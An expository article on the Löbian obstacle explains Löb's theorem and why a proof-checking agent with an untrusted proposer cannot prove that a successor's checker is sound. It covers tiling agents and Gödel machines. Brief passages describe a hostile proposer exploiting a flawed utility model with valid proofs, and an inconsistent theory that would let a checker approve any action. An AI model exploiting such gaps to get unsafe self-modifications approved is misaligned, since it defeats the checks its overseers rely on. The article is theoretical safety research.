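# The Löbian obstacle in proof-checking agents that approve successor checkers

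## Formal theories, proof checkers and Löb's theorem

The Löbian obstacle is a limit on what an artificial agent can approve when it acts only on mathematical proof. Such an agent might consist of a capable but untrusted proposer, which suggests actions and attaches a proof to each, and a small checker, which blocks any suggestion whose proof is not valid. To approve building a successor with its own checker, the agent needs a proof that whatever the new checker accepts is true. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 rules out such a proof if the new checker uses the same logic as the old one, or a stronger one. Logicians had known the underlying fact for decades, but Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, credits the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff with noticing that it is a more serious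 problem for a machine that may act only once it has verified a particular sentence.

The obstacle is a piece of mathematical logic before it is anything else, and the logic takes a little setting up.

### Theories, proofs and checkers

A formal theory has a precisely specified language, a set of axioms in that language, and rules for deriving new sentences from old ones. Its theorems are the sentences that can be derived from the axioms by these rules. A program must be able to check whether a given sentence is an axiom and whether a given step follows the rules.

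The standard example is Peano arithmetic, or PA, which deals with the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. It starts from seven simple axioms, such as "x + 0 = x" and "no number has 0 as its successor", which by themselves form Robinson arithmetic, or Q. PA adds induction, the principle that if a property holds of 0, and holds of n + 1 whenever it holds of n, then it holds of every number. There is one induction axiom for each property the language can express, so PA has infinitely many axioms. Norrish points out in *Gödel II* that the axioms are still decidable, because a program can check whether a sentence has the right shape. ZFC, the usual axiom system for set theory, is far stronger than PA and suffices for nearly all ordinary mathematics.

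A proof is a finite list of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier formulas by a rule. The last formula is the theorem. A proof checker is a program that tests each line of such a list in turn. The check requires no insight into the subject, and it always finishes. Isaacson (2019), in *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, traces this point to David Hilbert, who recognised that a formal proof is a concrete object much like a numeral, so a calculation can settle whether a given list proves a given formula.

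Whether a sentence has a proof is much harder to determine. A program can generate every possible list, shortest first, and run the checker on each. If a proof exists, the search will reach it. If none exists, the search runs forever, and an onlooker can't tell at any stage whether there is no proof or the search just hasn't reached it yet. Suber, in *Gödel's Proof*, warns students not to confuse a test for being a proof with a test for being a theorem; theories as strong as PA have only the first.

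No method avoids this. PA proves "program p halts" for every program that does halt, because the record of the finished run can serve as the proof. If PA proves no false claims of that sort, a test for provability in PA would also be a test for halting, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can test for halting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* gives the general result that every consistent theory containing Q is undecidable in this sense. Some weaker theories, such as the arithmetic of addition without multiplication, are decidable, but they cannot describe programs and proofs.

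### Consistency, soundness and checkable universal statements

A theory is consistent if it does not prove a contradiction. Logicians often use "0 = 1" as the contradiction, because any theory of arithmetic refutes it, and a theory that proves both a sentence and its negation proves everything. A theory is sound if all its theorems are true of the actual natural numbers. Every sound theory is consistent, but a consistent theory can be unsound, as an example based on Gödel's second theorem will show.

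People also apply the word "soundness" to programs. A checker program is sound if its code accepts only valid proofs, while a theory is sound if its axioms and rules prove only true sentences. A checker with no bugs, running on an unsound theory, will therefore accept valid proofs of false sentences. The Löbian obstacle concerns the soundness of theories, so it would remain even if every checker were free of bugs.

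Consistency guarantees soundness for one class of sentences, called Π1 (read "pi-one"). A Π1 sentence has the form "for every n, P(n)", where a finite calculation settles whether P(n) is true for any particular n. Fermat's Last Theorem, Isaacson's example, has this form because arithmetic can show whether any four specific numbers are a counterexample. Other examples are "this program never outputs 0" and the consistency of a theory, which amounts to "for every list of formulas, that list is not a proof of 0 = 1".

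If a Π1 statement is false, it has a counterexample, and even Q can verify that counterexample by calculation. A theory that contains Q and proves a false Π1 statement therefore also proves the statement's negation, which makes the theory inconsistent. Peter Smith concludes in his notes at Logic Matters that a theory of this kind is consistent exactly when all its Π1 theorems are true. A consistent theory can still prove false statements of a more complicated form, such as "for every n there is an m such that …".

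### Provability as a formula of arithmetic

A proof is a list of formulas, and in 1931 Kurt Gödel showed how to describe proofs in arithmetic by assigning a code number to every formula and every list of formulas. Checking a proof then becomes a calculation on numbers, and PA can express any calculation. For a chosen theory T, the formula Proof(p, φ) holds when p is the code of a proof of φ in T. Given any particular p and φ, T can prove either Proof(p, φ) or its negation, whichever is true.

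For a sentence φ, □φ abbreviates "there is a number p such that Proof(p, φ)", or in words, "φ is provable in T". The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* calls this notation slightly misleading, because □φ contains the code number of φ rather than φ itself. When more than one theory is being discussed, a subscript shows which one is meant, as in □_PA.

Three facts about □, the Hilbert–Bernays–Löb conditions, carry the whole argument:

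1. If T proves φ, then T proves □φ.
2. T proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
3. T proves □φ → □□φ.

The first condition holds because any proof of φ has a code number, and T can prove by calculation that this number codes a proof of φ. The second holds because joining a proof of φ → ψ to a proof of φ and adding ψ as a last line gives a proof of ψ, and T can describe this operation and prove that it always works. The third condition is that the reasoning behind the first can be carried out inside T. The idea is simple, but according to the textbook, the full verification for PA takes about a dozen pages of tedious detail.

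In *Löb's Theorem and Provability Predicates in Rocq*, Bailitis, Kirst and Forster used the proof assistant Rocq to verify that Löb's theorem follows from the three conditions. They also built a provability formula for an extension of PA and verified the first two conditions for it, leaving the third as future work. To cover all three conditions, they derived Löb's theorem from a formula that Lawrence Paulson had already constructed in Isabelle, another proof assistant.

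The reflection principle is the schema □φ → φ: if φ is provable, then φ. A theory of arithmetic would use this schema to express its own soundness, but it is not among the three items on the list. The principle has a weaker and a stronger form.

- Local reflection is the collection of all sentences □φ → φ, one for each sentence φ.
- Uniform reflection allows a variable. For each formula φ(n), it asserts: for all n, if □φ(n) then φ(n).

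Both are infinite collections. A single sentence meaning "everything T proves is true" would need a formula that defines truth, and the Stanford Encyclopedia entry cites Alfred Tarski's theorem that the language of arithmetic has no such formula.

*Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* (2023) notes that uniform reflection is properly stronger than local reflection over a weak background theory. When T proves "for all n, □φ(n)", uniform reflection directly gives "for all n, φ(n)". Local reflection gives φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on as separate sentences, with no general way to combine them into the universal claim. An agent needs the universal claim to know that its successor will be safe at every future step.

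### Gödel's second theorem and Löb's theorem

The sentence ¬□(0 = 1), often abbreviated Con(T), expresses the consistency of T. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, if T is a consistent formal theory with enough arithmetic (PA is more than enough), then T does not prove Con(T). Other theories may well prove it, and the theorem is no reason to doubt that T is consistent.

It also gives an example of a theory that is consistent but unsound, namely PA with the added axiom □_PA(0 = 1), which means "PA is inconsistent". The new theory is consistent because PA does not prove Con(PA), so adding the negation of Con(PA) creates no contradiction. It is unsound because the new axiom is false. This does not conflict with the result that consistent theories get Π1 claims right, because the axiom is a claim that a certain proof exists, which is not a Π1 claim.

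Löb's theorem came out of a question that Leon Henkin posed in 1952. Gödel had worked with a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability, and Henkin asked whether a sentence equivalent to its own provability is provable. Löb proved more generally that, for any sentence φ, if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ. Henkin's sentence satisfies the hypothesis, so it is provable.

The proof imitates Curry's paradox, an old joke argument that Santa Claus exists. The argument starts with the sentence "if this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists". If we assume the sentence is true, then what it states holds, so Santa Claus exists. This establishes "if the sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists", which is the sentence itself. So the sentence is true, and Santa Claus exists. Löb's proof replaces truth with provability, and the result is a theorem instead of a paradox.

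The self-reference comes from Gödel's diagonal lemma. For any formula A(x) with one variable, there is a sentence D such that T proves D ↔ A(the code of D). D can be read as "I have property A", although the lemma establishes only the equivalence, not that D has this meaning. Applying the lemma to "if x is provable, then φ" gives a sentence S that can be read as "if I am provable, then φ".

Now suppose T proves □φ → φ. Then T proves each of the following lines.

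1. S ↔ (□S → φ), by the diagonal lemma.
2. S → (□S → φ), which is half of line 1.
3. □(S → (□S → φ)), from line 2 by the first condition.
4. □S → □(□S → φ), from line 3 by the second condition.
5. □S → (□□S → □φ), from line 4 by the second condition again.
6. □S → □□S, by the third condition.
7. □S → □φ, from lines 5 and 6.
8. □φ → φ, the supposition.
9. □S → φ, from lines 7 and 8.
10. S, from lines 1 and 9, since line 9 is exactly what S is equivalent to.
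11. □S, from line 10 by the first condition.
12. φ, from lines 9 and 11.

Lines 1 to 7 hold for any φ, true or false. The proof depends on line 8, which introduces the assumption that T proves □φ → φ, meaning that T endorses its own proofs of φ. With this assumption, T can derive φ without using any facts about φ's subject matter. T can also prove a version of the theorem about itself, □(□φ → φ) → □φ.

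The simplest case takes Peano arithmetic (PA) as the theory and 0 = 1 as the sentence. The conditional "if 0 = 1 is provable in PA, then 0 = 1" is true, because PA does not prove 0 = 1 and a conditional with a false first half is true. But if PA proved this conditional, PA would also prove 0 = 1, by Löb's theorem, and would be inconsistent. So a consistent PA does not prove it. Since PA refutes 0 = 1, the conditional is equivalent in PA to "0 = 1 is not provable in PA", which is Con(PA). Gödel's second theorem is therefore the special case of Löb's theorem in which φ is 0 = 1.

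PA does prove "if 2 + 2 = 4 is provable, then 2 + 2 = 4", but only because it proves 2 + 2 = 4, and any statement implies a theorem. By Löb's theorem, PA proves the reflection instance □φ → φ for exactly those φ that it already proves, so the instances it can prove are of no use.

A stronger theory can prove the soundness of a weaker one. For example, ZFC proves □_PA φ → φ for every sentence φ of arithmetic. PA cannot do the same for ZFC. If PA proved that ZFC is consistent, then ZFC, which proves everything PA does, would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out if ZFC is consistent.

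Adding just one axiom, Con(PA), to PA yields a theory that proves much of PA's soundness, namely □_PA φ → φ for every Π1 sentence φ. The proof carries out the earlier argument about counterexamples inside the new theory. If φ were false, PA could verify a counterexample and so prove ¬φ. If PA also proved φ, it would be inconsistent, contrary to the new axiom. Smith's notes at Logic Matters show that adding Con(T) to a theory T is equivalent to adding all of T's Π1 reflection. But the enlarged theory cannot prove Π1 reflection for itself, any more than PA could.

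Redefining provability does not offer a useful escape. Suppose a proof of φ counts only if no proof with a smaller code number has a conclusion that directly contradicts φ. For a consistent theory T, this definition picks out the same theorems, and T can now prove "no two provable sentences contradict each other". But as Smith explains, every theory can prove its own version of this sentence, even an inconsistent theory, so proving it gives no information about whether the theory is consistent. The redefinition also breaks the second condition, since two acceptable proofs may no longer combine into an acceptable one. Bailitis and colleagues make the related point that a formula which merely identifies the right theorems is too weak for Löb's theorem. The formula must also allow the theory to prove facts about how proofs combine.

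### One proof in hand, all proofs in advance

A theory T can still use its own proofs. Given a concrete proof of φ, T can prove φ by repeating that proof. Nogina (2014), in *On a Hierarchy of Reflection Principles in Peano Arithmetic*, states the principle for explicit proofs that, for every particular p and φ, PA proves Proof(p, φ) → φ. This can be shown without assuming that PA is sound. If p codes a proof of φ, then PA proves φ, and the conditional follows. If p does not, PA can prove by calculation that it does not, and the conditional follows because its first half is false.

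For each p separately, PA can prove Proof(p, φ) → φ. If p is a proof of φ, PA can prove φ by copying p, and otherwise it can prove that p is not a proof of φ. But unless φ is already a theorem, PA has no single proof of "for every p, Proof(p, φ) → φ", which is logically equivalent to □φ → φ.

Nogina considers the case where the agent has only the information that "p is a proof of φ" is provable, rather than the proof p itself. The principle "if it is provable that p is a proof of φ, then φ" is equivalent to Con(PA), so PA does not prove all of its instances. Adding more provability operators in front of "p is a proof of φ" gives an infinite series of principles, each strictly stronger than the last and all weaker than full local reflection.

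The same gap exists for universal statements. A theory can prove that every instance is provable without being able to prove the universal statement itself. Weaver gives an example in which φ(n) is "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in T". T can prove "for all n, □φ(n)" by considering two cases. If n does not code such a proof, a calculation confirms this, and T can reproduce the calculation. If n does code one, T is inconsistent and proves everything, including φ(n). But "for all n, φ(n)" is Con(T), which T does not prove if it is consistent.

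This has an odd practical consequence for a machine that must prove a sentence A before it acts. Weaver imagines that the machine builds an assistant that reasons in the same theory, and the assistant reports a proof of A. Although the machine may know that the assistant reasons correctly in that theory, it can conclude only □A. To conclude A, it has to obtain the proof and check it line by line, even if the proof is astronomically long and a short argument already shows that it exists.

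## How a proof-checking agent approves a successor, and the step that fails

Needing the proof itself in hand doesn't affect most of a machine's decisions, because the proof arrives with the proposal. It matters when the proposal is to build another machine, which will act on proofs that nobody has found yet. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) works through this case for an agent simple enough to write down completely.

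### The proposer, the checker and the fallback action

The agent makes one observation, o, and then takes one action, a, each from a finite set. An action includes everything the agent does. It may have an external part, such as moving a robot's arm, and it has an internal part, which is the program the agent will run afterwards. Rewriting its own code therefore counts as an action, and so does leaving the code unchanged.

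Fallenstein and Soares follow Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring in treating the agent as part of the world. The agent therefore has to predict how its future versions will behave, as it would for anything else in its environment. Most formal models of artificial agents instead place the agent outside its environment and have it assume that its future self will keep choosing well.

The function EU(o, a) gives the expected utility, between 0 and 1, of taking action a after observing o. It contains essentially all of the agent's model of the world. The agent needs only the function's definition, written in the language of set theory, to work with proofs about it, and never has to calculate the function's values.

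The agent itself consists of three programs:

- The fallback policy, f, is a simple program that gives a default action f(o) for each observation.
- The proposer is a capable program that nobody fully trusts. Given o, it returns either an error or an action a together with a formal proof.
- The checker tests whether the proof is valid in a fixed theory T, such as ZFC, and whether it ends in the target theorem, EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, f(o)).

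If the proof passes, the agent does a. If it fails, or if the proposer returns an error, the agent does f(o). Kumar and Fallenstein (2017), in *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning*, fit the design into three lines of pseudocode: run the proposer to get a command and a proof, output the command if the proof checks, and otherwise output the default. (The original papers call the proposer the "suggester" and the checker the "verifier".)

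The fallback policy can be very modest. Fallenstein and Soares suggest "do nothing", because it is at least unlikely to destroy the world. The proposer is meant to find something better.

Programmers have used the same division of labour for decades. Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, traces it to LCF, a 1970s proof assistant in which a small trusted checker validated evidence from an untrusted front end. Amin applies it to systems that modify themselves, where language models could supply both the modifications and the proofs. One example modifies an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. The checker accepts a change that makes a number act as multiplication, so that (2 3 4) evaluates to 24, because a proof shows that programs which already worked, such as (+ 1 2), keep their old results. It rejects a change that would double every numerical result,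 because no such proof exists.

### Why the agent should do at least as well as its fallback

The argument for trusting the three-part agent is that it does at least as well as its fallback policy, whatever it observes. If it takes the fallback action, it does exactly as well. If it takes some other action a, the checker has accepted a proof in T that EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, f(o)), so a is at least as good as the fallback action.

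This argument doesn't depend on how the proposer works, so the conclusion holds even if the proposer is full of bugs or hostile. But the guarantee covers only what EU measures. If EU is a bad model of the world or of what people want, a hostile proposer could exploit the error with valid proofs.

In the second case, the checker establishes that T proves the inequality, and the argument then treats the inequality as true. This step is justified only if T is sound, at least for sentences of this kind. Fallenstein and Soares acknowledge that the argument works for anyone who believes that the theorems of T are true. Most mathematicians would assume this about ZFC.

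The designers make this assumption, but the agent doesn't have to. Its code carries out a proposal when the check succeeds, without needing a proof that acting on checked proofs is a good idea. The agent does need such a proof when it considers building another agent that works the same way.

### The same argument inside the theory

Suppose the action a is to build a successor or become one. The successor has the same design as the present agent, with a fallback policy f′, a new proposer, and a checker that accepts proofs in a theory T′. It will make its own observation, o′. Let s(o′) be the action it takes after o′, whether that is the fallback action or one its proposer suggested.

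To approve the successor, the current agent must prove in T the usual target theorem, EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, f(o)). Fallenstein and Soares wanted the agent to be able to use the argument that persuaded its designers to build it. This is difficult because the designers argued in ordinary language, from outside T, while the agent has to give the argument as a formal proof in T.

EU′(o′, a′) is the expected utility of the successor's taking action a′ after observing o′. The formula φ(o′, a′) abbreviates EU′(o′, a′) ≥ EU′(o′, f′(o′)), which means that after o′, the action a′ is at least as good as the new fallback action. This is the target theorem that the successor's own checker will look for. T has to prove every line of the following derivation.

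1. EU(o, a) = P(breakdown) · B + the sum, over all o′, of P(o′) · EU′(o′, s(o′)).
2. P(breakdown) · B + the sum, over all o′, of P(o′) · EU′(o′, f′(o′)) ≥ EU(o, f(o)).
3. For every o′, either □_T′ φ(o′, s(o′)) or s(o′) = f′(o′).
4. For every o′ and a′, □_T′ φ(o′, a′) → φ(o′, a′).
5. For every o′, φ(o′, s(o′)).
6. EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, f(o)).

Line 1 gives the value of self-modifying, which is the average value of what the successor will do, weighted by probability. P(o′) is the probability that the successor will observe o′. "Breakdown" means that the successor no longer follows the pattern of making an observation and carrying out the chosen action, perhaps because something in the world has damaged it. B is the expected utility in that case.

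Line 2 compares the two fallback policies. Its left side is the value of a successor that ignores its proposer and always takes its own fallback action. This value must be at least that of the present agent's fallback action. Lines 1 and 2 are facts about the environment, and Fallenstein and Soares assume that T can prove them. For a machine in a real environment, proving them could easily be most of the work.

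The agent can verify line 3 from the successor's code. The code takes an action other than f′(o′) only after the checker has accepted a proof of φ for that action, so a proof in T′ exists. The agent can establish this for all observations at once by examining how the program branches, without running it or knowing anything about the new proposer. It must also verify that the checker is sound, meaning that it accepts only valid proofs, but that is an ordinary problem in software verification.

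According to line 4, if T′ proves that an action is as good as the fallback, then the action is as good as the fallback. This is the reflection principle for T′, applied to one kind of sentence. Fallenstein and Soares assume the principle for every formula with a number variable (uniform reflection) and then apply it to φ.

By line 3, each action of the successor is either the fallback action or one for which a proof of φ exists in T′. The fallback action is as good as itself, and a proof of φ in T′ makes φ true by line 4, so every s(o′) is at least as good as f′(o′), which is line 5. Since probabilities are never negative, the total in line 1 is at least as large as the left side of line 2, which is at least EU(o, f(o)). This gives line 6, the target theorem, so the agent can build the successor.

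### What goes wrong when the two theories are the same

The natural choice is T′ = T, since an agent fixing a small inefficiency in its code would hardly expect to have to change its logic too. But a consistent theory cannot prove line 4 about itself, except in a useless case.

To see why, suppose T can prove that, for some observation o′, some action a′ is worse than the fallback action. Almost any interesting situation includes such an action, for example setting fire to the laboratory. T then proves that φ(o′, a′) is false. If T also proved line 4, it would prove that φ(o′, a′) is not provable in T. Since an inconsistent theory proves everything, T would then prove its own consistency, Con(T), and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it would be inconsistent.

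Löb's theorem gives a more general result without first finding a bad action. If T proves □_T φ(o′, a′) → φ(o′, a′) for every observation o′ and action a′, then it also proves φ(o′, a′) for all of them. As Fallenstein and Soares remark, no action could then be worse than the fallback action, so the new fallback policy would be the worst possible policy. Line 4 is therefore available only when no action by the successor could be worse than its fallback, and in that case there would be no need for a checker.

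A stronger T′ doesn't help. If T can verify that T′ proves everything T proves, then line 4 for T′ would give line 4 for T, with the same consequences.

The designers could try adding line 4 to T as an axiom, using Gödel's diagonal lemma to define a theory that extends ZFC and contains the reflection principle for itself, including the new axioms. By the argument just given, that theory is inconsistent, so it contains a valid proof of every target theorem. A checker using it could approve any action, as long as the proposer found the right proof.

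If T and T′ are both ZFC, which nearly everyone believes is consistent, the agent behaves safely but cannot justify the rewrite. Fallenstein and Soares discuss partial remedies, such as giving each successor a weaker theory, but their basic derivation stops at line 4.

### An example with numbers

Suppose the successor will make the first of two possible observations with probability 0.6, make the second with probability 0.3, and break down with probability 0.1. A breakdown is worth 0, and the new fallback action is worth 0.5 after either observation. If the present agent does not build the successor, it will take its own fallback action, which is worth 0.4.

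If the successor always took its fallback action, it would be worth 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.45. This is more than 0.4, so line 2 holds. The remaining step is to show that the successor will do at least this well when it uses its proposer.

| What happens next | Probability | Provable value with line 4 | Provable value without line 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First observation | 0.6 | at least 0.5 | at least 0 |
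| Second observation | 0.3 | at least 0.5 | at least 0 |
| Breakdown | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted total | | at least 0.45 | at least 0 |

With line 4, the agent can prove that any action the successor takes is worth at least 0.5, so building the successor is worth at least 0.45 and the agent goes ahead. Without line 4, it can prove only that any non-default action comes with a proof in T′. The provable lower bound on the successor's value then falls to 0, which holds only because utilities are never negative. The agent cannot show that building the successor is worth more than 0.4, so it takes its old fallback action.

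Establishing line 4 for the more likely observation alone would not be enough, because it would guarantee only 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, which is less than 0.4.

The successor may do much better than the lower bound of 0 that the agent can prove. Suppose its proposer would find actions worth 0.9 after the first observation and 0.8 after the second. The successor would then be worth 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.78, nearly twice as much as the old fallback action, and the agent would still reject it. A person who was 99.99% sure that ZFC is sound would value the successor at about 0.45 or more. The agent cannot use that kind of confidence, because its rule requires a proof of the inequality.

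A simpler successor has no proposer or checker and always takes the new fallback action. Line 5 is trivial for this machine because every action it takes is the fallback action, so the agent can prove that it is worth exactly 0.45 and can license it. If T is sound, adding a proposer and a checker can only improve the machine, yet doing so reduces its provable value from 0.45 to 0. The agent can approve a successor that follows a fixed policy, but it has trouble approving one that, like itself, uses proofs to decide what to do.

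### From trusting the proposer to trusting the theory

The proposer is separate from the checker so that the proposer doesn't have to be trusted, and this still works in the successor. Line 3 holds for any new proposer, so if the agent also had line 4, it could approve a successor whose proposer is far more capable than its own.

The agent has no reason to believe T′, the theory behind the next checker, and testing the checker's code can't provide one. It needs a reason to believe that valid proofs in T′ have true conclusions, at least when they concern the utility of actions. When the designers built the first agent, they relied on their own belief in the same claim about T, but they can't give the agent that belief as a theorem of T.

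The present agent could, it seems, easily avoid the problem by checking the successor's proofs in advance. The model allows only finitely many observations, and the proposer is a deterministic program, so in principle the agent could run the successor's code on every possible observation, collect the proofs its proposer produces, and check them one by one. If T′ = T, each of these is a proof in the agent's own theory, so the agent can copy it and obtain its conclusion directly, reaching line 5 without line 4.

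This is logically sound, and it shows that the obstacle affects one general method of approving successors rather than every individual case. But it requires the agent to work out in advance everything its successor will ever do. An agent that could do this would gain little from building the successor, since it could store the answers in a table instead.

Researchers in this field call the underlying idea the Vingean principle, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. *New report*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announcement of a 2015 paper by its researchers Fallenstein and Soares, explains that a self-improving agent can think about its smarter successors only in abstract terms, because an agent that could foresee everything they would do would already have to be as intelligent as they are. Similarly, someone playing a much stronger chess opponent can be confident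 of losing without knowing which moves will beat them.

Line 3 of the derivation is abstract because it describes all of the successor's possible actions through the rule that selects them, without naming any of them. Line 4 is then the only link between that rule and good results. Kumar and Fallenstein add that an agent may need to rely on more powerful peers as well as on successors, and would have to reason about those peers in the same abstract way.

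### Where the obstacle came from

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the problem in a 2013 draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. Their agents "tile" because each approves the construction of another very like itself, with similar goals, and the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. In the main part of the draft, the agents pursued a fixed goal instead of maximising a utility, and each acted only on a proof that the action would either achieve the goal or leave things as they were. A parent could prove that its child would take only actions the child had proved acceptable, but it could not go on to prove that those actions were acceptable, which is the gap between lines 3 and 5.

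In his announcement of the draft *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (2013), Yudkowsky reports that Mihaly Barasz and Paul Christiano helped refine the work at a MIRI workshop in November 2012, before a second workshop the following April. He also explains why someone would want an AI to require proof before it rewrites itself. Such an AI may rewrite itself many times, and if each rewrite carries an independent risk of catastrophe, the risks accumulate. A 1% chance of disaster on each of 100 rewrites leaves only about a 37% chance of getting through all of them. Testing each new version on sample problems leaves such a risk every time.

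With proofs, the risk does not grow with each rewrite, because everything that follows from true axioms is true, however many steps there are. Yudkowsky thought that proof might be practical for this purpose because a program's code runs on a computer chip, which is far more predictable than the outside world. But the protection against accumulating risk depends on the axioms being true, and because of the Löbian obstacle, an agent using those axioms cannot prove this in the form it needs.

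None of these authors expected real machines to work this way. Fallenstein and Soares call reasoning about the world by formal logic alone an unrealistic assumption, but they defend it by arguing that logic is a natural tool for reasoning about source code and that similar difficulties probably arise in other frameworks. MIRI claims only that formal proof was the best available model of abstract reasoning. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post argued that an AI could be designed in so many ways that work on any one design was very unlikely to matter. Yudkowsky replied that a precise failure is useful even when the model is wrong, because it gives researchers something definite to improve on.

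His own example of such a failure is the split between proposer and checker, which he wrote does not carry over to agents that reason with probabilities, because probabilistic reasoning is not monotonic. New information never invalidates a valid proof, so the checker can ignore whatever the proposer left out. But one more piece of evidence can completely change a probability, so an untrusted proposer might mislead the checker by omitting evidence. Fallenstein and Soares's agent avoids this problem because its proofs are about EU, which has a fixed mathematical definition.

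Later work on tiling still refers to the obstacle. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), which uses expected utility in place of proof, begins by noting that the earlier approach ran into serious obstacles because of Löb's theorem.

### Gödel machines

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) introduced the best-known design for a machine that rewrites itself on the strength of proofs, ten years before the tiling draft. The Gödel machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a proof searcher that runs alongside it. The machine's axioms describe its hardware, its initial code, the environment and a utility function. The searcher works through pairs of replacement programs and proofs. As soon as it proves that switching to a replacement now has higher utility than keeping the current code, the machine switches. Fallenstein and Soares use a relaxed version, which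 requires only that switching be at least as good.

The searcher tries out arbitrary programs for generating proofs, which serve as the proposer. These programs can add to a proof only through a few fixed instructions, such as "append this axiom" or "apply this rule", so they cannot insert a step that the system does not allow. The fixed instructions serve as the checker, but the replacement program may overwrite them along with nearly everything else. A contributor to the forum discussion *AI reflection problem* observed that the machine swaps its whole source code at once, with no separate procedure for replacing the proof verifier. The proof that justifies a switch therefore has to cover whatever checker the new code contains.

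Schmidhuber's main theorem is that, if the axioms are consistent, any switch the machine makes is globally optimal in the sense that making it has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find another. This is because leaving the code as it is includes continuing the search and making any better switch that turns up later. Consistency is too weak an assumption, since the argument needs the target theorem to be true and a consistent theory can prove false sentences. More importantly for the Löbian obstacle, Schmidhuber's theorem covers only what follows once the machine has proved that a switch is worthwhile. It doesn't show that the machine can prove this about a successor that will itself act on proofs.

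Schmidhuber comes close to the problem when he asks what prevents later self-changes from being destructive. He answers that the machine makes the first change only if it is provably useful given all the later changes it sets in motion. This accurately describes what the target theorem requires, and it is also why the theorem is so hard to prove. The later changes will depend on proofs that the new version accepts. To show that those changes will be beneficial, the present version must establish that the proofs have true conclusions, as in line 4.

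One of Schmidhuber's examples shows how easy the requirement is to miss. He suggests that it may be easy to prove the benefit of making part of the proof searcher twice as fast, since the change takes almost no time compared with the machine's lifetime. But a faster searcher helps only if the rewrites it finds are good. If the theory were unsound, the machine might reach a disastrous rewrite in half the time. A machine that cannot rule this out needs a further argument before it can approve even the speed-up.

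Schmidhuber acknowledges that Gödel's results limit the machine, which has to ignore any improvement it cannot prove is one. He thinks this should not worry us, because if no proof exists, "humans cannot do much either". But people who believe that T is sound have a short and convincing argument for approving a successor that uses T. The machine lacks that argument because it is confined to T, even though its designers relied on the same belief when they switched it on.

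Fallenstein and Soares identify a second difficulty, which comes from the machine's fallback action. They describe a Gödel machine as a checker agent whose fallback action is to continue as a checker agent, with the same fallback action at the next step, and so on. The machine must compare any proposed rewrite with continuing unchanged, so it needs an upper limit on how well it would do unchanged. It can't prove a useful limit because T can't prove its own consistency. If T were inconsistent, the unchanged machine could accept a proof of anything, and its proposer might happen to use the contradiction to justify the best possible policy. The machine therefore can't prove that a proposed action is strictly better than continuing unchanged.

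Suppose, with the earlier probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, that the fallback action is now to remain a checker agent and that some action would be worth 1 after each observation. The machine might achieve only 0.4 by staying as it is, but the best upper limit this reasoning gives is 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.9. Even a simple action that is provably worth 0.8 and involves no successor would fail the comparison. The obstacle now affects both sides of the inequality, because the machine cannot prove a high enough lower limit on the value of a successor that uses proofs or a low enough upper limit on the value of staying as it is.

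The axioms sometimes determine how much the machine could gain by waiting, so Fallenstein and Soares are too sweeping when they apply this limit to every action. Schmidhuber describes an environment in which the machine earns the maximum reward by repeatedly pressing a lever, but its initial program starts with a long set-up phase that earns nothing. A short proof shows that the machine should stop the set-up and start pressing, since every moment of delay loses reward whatever it might prove later. Schmidhuber notes that in such environments the machine may delete its proof searcher altogether. The proof is easy because the reward from either option doesn't depend on whether theorems the machine has yet to find are true.

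## Which claims about a successor's checker can be proved

Someone who calls a successor's checker "sound" may mean any of three things, and an agent needs all three before it can license the successor:

- (a) The program accepts only valid proofs in its theory, T′.
- (b) The theorems of T′ are true.
- (c) The sentence that the checker wants proved really expresses the goal.

Suppose the new checker accepts a proof of φ. Then φ is a theorem of T′ by (a), so it is true by (b), so the action is good by (c). In the derivation for licensing a successor, (a) is the software problem behind line 3, and (b) is line 4. The derivation assumes (c) by assuming that EU measures the right thing.

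A theory can usually prove (a) about a checker for its own proofs. Löb's theorem blocks (b), and part of (c) lies outside mathematics. Programmers have been verifying real proof checkers for about twenty years, and their results divide in the same way.

### What a theory can prove about its own checker

Let V be a checker for proofs in T. Claim (a) is that, for every p and φ, if V accepts p as a proof of φ, then Proof(p, φ). It compares a program's behaviour with a definition, as does the claim that a sorting routine puts its input in order. PA can prove claim (a) for a sensibly written checker of PA proofs by induction on the number of lines in p, because V passes a line only if that line is an axiom or follows by a rule from lines already passed.

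Löb's theorem doesn't block this argument, because the conclusion is only that φ has a proof. The argument doesn't depend on whether φ is true, so it would also work for a checker of an inconsistent theory.

Suppose T proves that V accepts all valid proofs in T and nothing else. If T is consistent, it still cannot prove the very similar statement that V never accepts a proof of 0 = 1, because that statement is then equivalent to Con(T).

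Claim (a) can also depend on T's consistency because of how the checker is written. For example, a checker might search all numbers smaller than p for a proof of 0 = 1 in T before testing p, and accept p regardless of its contents if it finds one. If T is consistent, the search always fails, so this checker accepts exactly the same proofs as V. But T cannot prove that the checker accepts only valid proofs, because this would imply that no proof of 0 = 1 exists. This example is artificial, but a milder version of the difficulty arose in the verification of a real checker for the proof assistant Lean.

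### A perfect checker for a faulty logic

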